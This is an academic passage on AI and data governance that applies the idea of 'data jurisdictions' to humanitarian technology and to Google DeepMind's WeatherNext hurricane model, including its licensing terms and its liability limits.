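In *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation* (2025), Huq reviews three books on the rivalry between states. He expects the powers to agree only on less important questions, because the conflict between the United States and China will prevent agreement on the rest. One of the books, Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires*, describes a market-driven American model, a state-driven Chinese one and a rights-driven European one. Bradford expects the European model to become the leading alternative to China's. Huq notes that Colorado's 2024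 AI law sorts systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does, so describing a country by a single model can hide considerable variety within it.

Another of the books, Aynne Kokas's *Trafficking Data*, traces how personal data that companies collected for profit in the United States ends up within reach of the Chinese state. This complicates the idea that norms travel with data, because a format may bring its makers' assumptions into a new project, but using it does not bind the new holder to the makers' promises.

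In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, although American apps also collect and sell personal data. Johns and Compton's three types of jurisdiction cannot explain why Congress treated TikTok differently, because TikTok and its American competitors all belong to the market jurisdiction. A study of rival states explains it easily, but would have more trouble explaining Twitter's ban on sharing raw tweets, which had little to do with the company's nationality.

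We can separate the two kinds of conflict by imagining that everyone involved in a project worked in the same country. Twitter could still have withheld its tweets, but the disaster agency could have used NASA's hotspots if NASA had been an Indonesian agency.

Obendiek's *What Are We Actually Talking About?* (2021) comes closer to Johns and Compton. Obendiek studies three transatlantic conflicts over data and finds that the parties had different ideas of what data are. Some saw data as a matter of individual rights, which they linked to sovereignty. Others saw data as a neutral instrument for security cooperation, an economic resource that needs little regulation, or a collective resource that calls for universal rights and global rules.

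The economic conception resembles the market jurisdiction, and the collective one partly resembles public science. The security conception has no counterpart among Johns and Compton's types, which is a serious gap for anyone applying those types to AI, given the trade restrictions on advanced chips that Huq describes. But Obendiek studies open conflicts, while Johns and Compton look for norms that spread because nobody thought to contest them.

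### From jurisdictions to interfaces and contracts

Johns's 2023 book *#Help* continues the inquiry into humanitarian technology but makes the interface its central concept. An interface is a surface, such as a disaster dashboard, where separate spaces meet and people can interact across them. Wong points out that designers want interfaces to make interaction easy, whereas state borders make it harder. In MIND, the UN disaster tool that Johns examines, this ease has a drawback because users do not see the terms on which companies collected and supplied the data.

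The article's discussion of contracts is probably its most useful part for AI governance. Johns and Compton describe data contracts as creating a "miniature-yet-nested legal order", which settles who collects a dataset, who maintains it and who has access. Because these contracts also draw in national law, they give the parties a court that can settle disputes, which data jurisdictions lack. The people whose data a contract covers are usually not parties to it, so they don't gain access to a court this way.

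Wong complains that Johns leaves contracts until late in the book, and that the book is "strangely mute" on neighbouring fields such as human rights and immigration, although its ideas could apply there. Extending Johns's work to AI in general therefore goes further than Johns did in the book.

Wong also wishes Johns had used network theory, in which a broker connects groups that otherwise have little contact. She suggests that large humanitarian organisations helped spread digital technology by acting as brokers. The idea would improve Johns and Compton's account too, since Pulse Lab Jakarta was a broker between the government and the technology companies.

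### What Johns says about AI

Du and Johns (2026), in *Encounters in International Law*, discuss how Johns came to study digital technology. She first studied the algorithms in scientific models of the Mekong River, but came to think it more promising to study the data flows through which algorithms learn and who has a right to those data. The 2019 article also starts with data flows and rights to data.

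Her main concern about AI in the interview is ownership. Companies hold much of the data and the capacity to train models, so they influence who gets access and on what terms. A government that has to ask a company for data about its own territory becomes a customer and depends on that relationship to keep governing.

Johns's example is Palantir, an American data analytics company that reworked the basket of foods the World Food Programme distributes. She presumes Palantir had instructions to preserve its nutritional value. But she argues that a contractor tends to reduce the task to quantities that can be recorded in a ledger, while international organisations have historically also asked how people came to need food. This is a clearer conflict between commercial and humanitarian norms than anything in the abstract of the 2019 article, because it affects what the software optimises.

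Technology companies also use humanitarian work as a testing ground, as Johns says in both this interview and the Ravn and Johns interview. Because emergencies are urgent and the rules are often loose, companies can try things there that they could not or would not try elsewhere. AI regulators therefore have reason to be careful with humanitarian exemptions.

Johns does not think the present arrangement is inevitable. She mentions Māori communities creating their own datasets and training models, and pilot projects in Amsterdam and Barcelona that put residents' data in openly governed repositories so that the value returns to the city. Such projects are more ambitious than jurisdictional analysis because their members try to set the norms for their data from the start, rather than work out later whose norms they have accepted.

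She also defends the use of case studies, explaining that a common lawyer does not need a case to be representative, because it can raise a large question without proving a general rule. That is a fair defence of studying two UN websites in depth, but it does not support general claims about how often blind spots emerge.

The term "data jurisdiction" seems to have had little influence so far. Ulbricht and Yeung discuss it at length, but they edited the special issue in which it appeared. *Global Governance by Data* (2026), which Johns edited with Gavin Sullivan and Dimitri Van Den Meerssche, has a part called "Data Ecologies and Jurisdictions". Its chapters cover supply chains, environmental governance and Argo, a network of floats that measure ocean conditions. They take up similar problems, but a shared word in a heading is only slight evidence that the concept has spread.

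### An AI model for hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center, part of NOAA, now uses an AI cyclone model from Google DeepMind. Like CycloMon, the model maps cyclones, but it also predicts them. The writer, not Johns and Compton, applies the idea of data jurisdictions to this model.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced its partnership with the center in June 2025. That season, the model helped forecasters predict that Hurricane Melissa would intensify rapidly and strike Jamaica, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). Its three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

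Most of the training data comes from public science. Google DeepMind used nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data, along with IBTrACS, a NOAA archive of nearly 5,000 past storms. Google's guide to WeatherNext 2, the model family that includes the cyclone version, lists two atmospheric datasets, ERA5 and HRES-fc0, both from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation. ERA5 reconstructs past weather, and HRES-fc0 contains the starting conditions for ECMWF's own forecasts. WeatherNext 2 also needs HRES-fc0 to begin each new forecast, so it relies on European public data every day.

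These datasets have their own standards. ERA5 describes the atmosphere on a fairly coarse grid, which smooths out a cyclone's strongest winds. That may be acceptable to a scientist studying the global climate but not to someone deciding whether a roof will hold. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tests models of this type against different reference data, partly to see whether biases from ERA5 remain after further training. Google DeepMind also trained its cyclone model on expert-curated storm records, which should help.

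Who may use the forecasts depends on the form they want them in. The table combines Google's page on its open models with the conditions in its guide to the terms of service.

| Form | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Code and trained weights of WeatherNext 2 | Anyone may download and adapt them under open licences |
| Forecasts for a time at least one hour in the past | Anyone may share and adapt them if they credit the source |
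| Forecasts for the present or future | Users must accept special terms that restrict sharing |
| WeatherNext models on Google Cloud | Customers may not use them to develop a similar or competing product |

Under the one-hour rule, a forecast gets its open licence only after the time it predicts has passed. Scientists can then check whether the forecast was right, but it is too late to use it for emergency work such as evacuating a village.

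For live forecasts, the June 2025 version of Google's *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* allows people to build new services from the data, but recolouring or reformatting the data does not count as a new service. A public website that merely drew Google's predicted storm tracks on its own map would therefore probably break the terms. Johns and Compton write about norms implicit in data formats, but this contract explicitly defines which format changes matter.

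The same version excludes residents of Indonesia, Japan and South Korea, and of countries under American sanctions, such as Iran and Cuba. Pulse Lab Jakarta's Indonesian staff could not have put live forecasts into CycloMon under these terms. Google gives no specific reason for excluding the first three countries. Their own laws on who can issue weather forecasts may explain the exclusion, and if so, an analysis of commercial and scientific norms would miss it.

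The suppliers accept very little responsibility for errors. Google's data catalogue includes a notice that neither the European Commission nor ECMWF is responsible for any use of the European climate data. Under the 2025 terms, Google provides live forecasts "as is" and limits its total liability to $500, even for its own negligence. Anyone who publishes findings from the forecasts must add that the data are "not intended, validated, or approved for real world use". Yet Google DeepMind advertises the model's real-world impact in the case of Melissa.

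The hurricane center may have a separate agreement with Google, as Pulse Lab Jakarta had with Twitter. Google advises everyone else to defer to official warnings, which leaves public forecasters with most of the responsibility. Responsibility is still clearer here than in Haze Gazer, where no agency had a duty to vouch for the map. A forecaster at the center can compare the model with others and reject its prediction.

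Someone in Jamaica deciding whether to leave home before Hurricane Melissa was in a more complicated position, because they depended on European data, an American company's model, American forecasters and Jamaica's own weather service. If the forecast had been wrong, investigators might have struggled to explain why, since Google DeepMind acknowledges that nobody fully understands how the model predicts so well from such coarse data. The terms send disputes to courts in Santa Clara County, California, unless local law prevents it, but a resident who had never accepted them would not be a party to the contract.

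A comparison of American, European and Chinese regulation would miss much of this. Google and the hurricane center are both American, but Google restricts the sharing of live forecasts, while the center exists to warn the public. Google has done nothing improper with the European data, because ECMWF's open licence permits commercial use. Google DeepMind has also given a good deal back by releasing the model. But Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* describes a newer model that is going into Google's search engine, maps and business services, and Google's terms guide does not list it as open.

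Jurisdictional analysis is easier here than it was for Haze Gazer, because anyone can read Google's terms. But users can't easily change those terms, since anyone who rejects a revision has to stop using the live data. Johns observes in the 2026 interview that a small Pacific island state has far less chance than the United States of renegotiating its relationship with the major technology companies. Such a state's weather office could still run the smallest open version of the model in a free online notebook. This would avoid the restrictions on Google's live forecasts, but the office would have to find suitable starting data and take responsibility for any mistakes itself.
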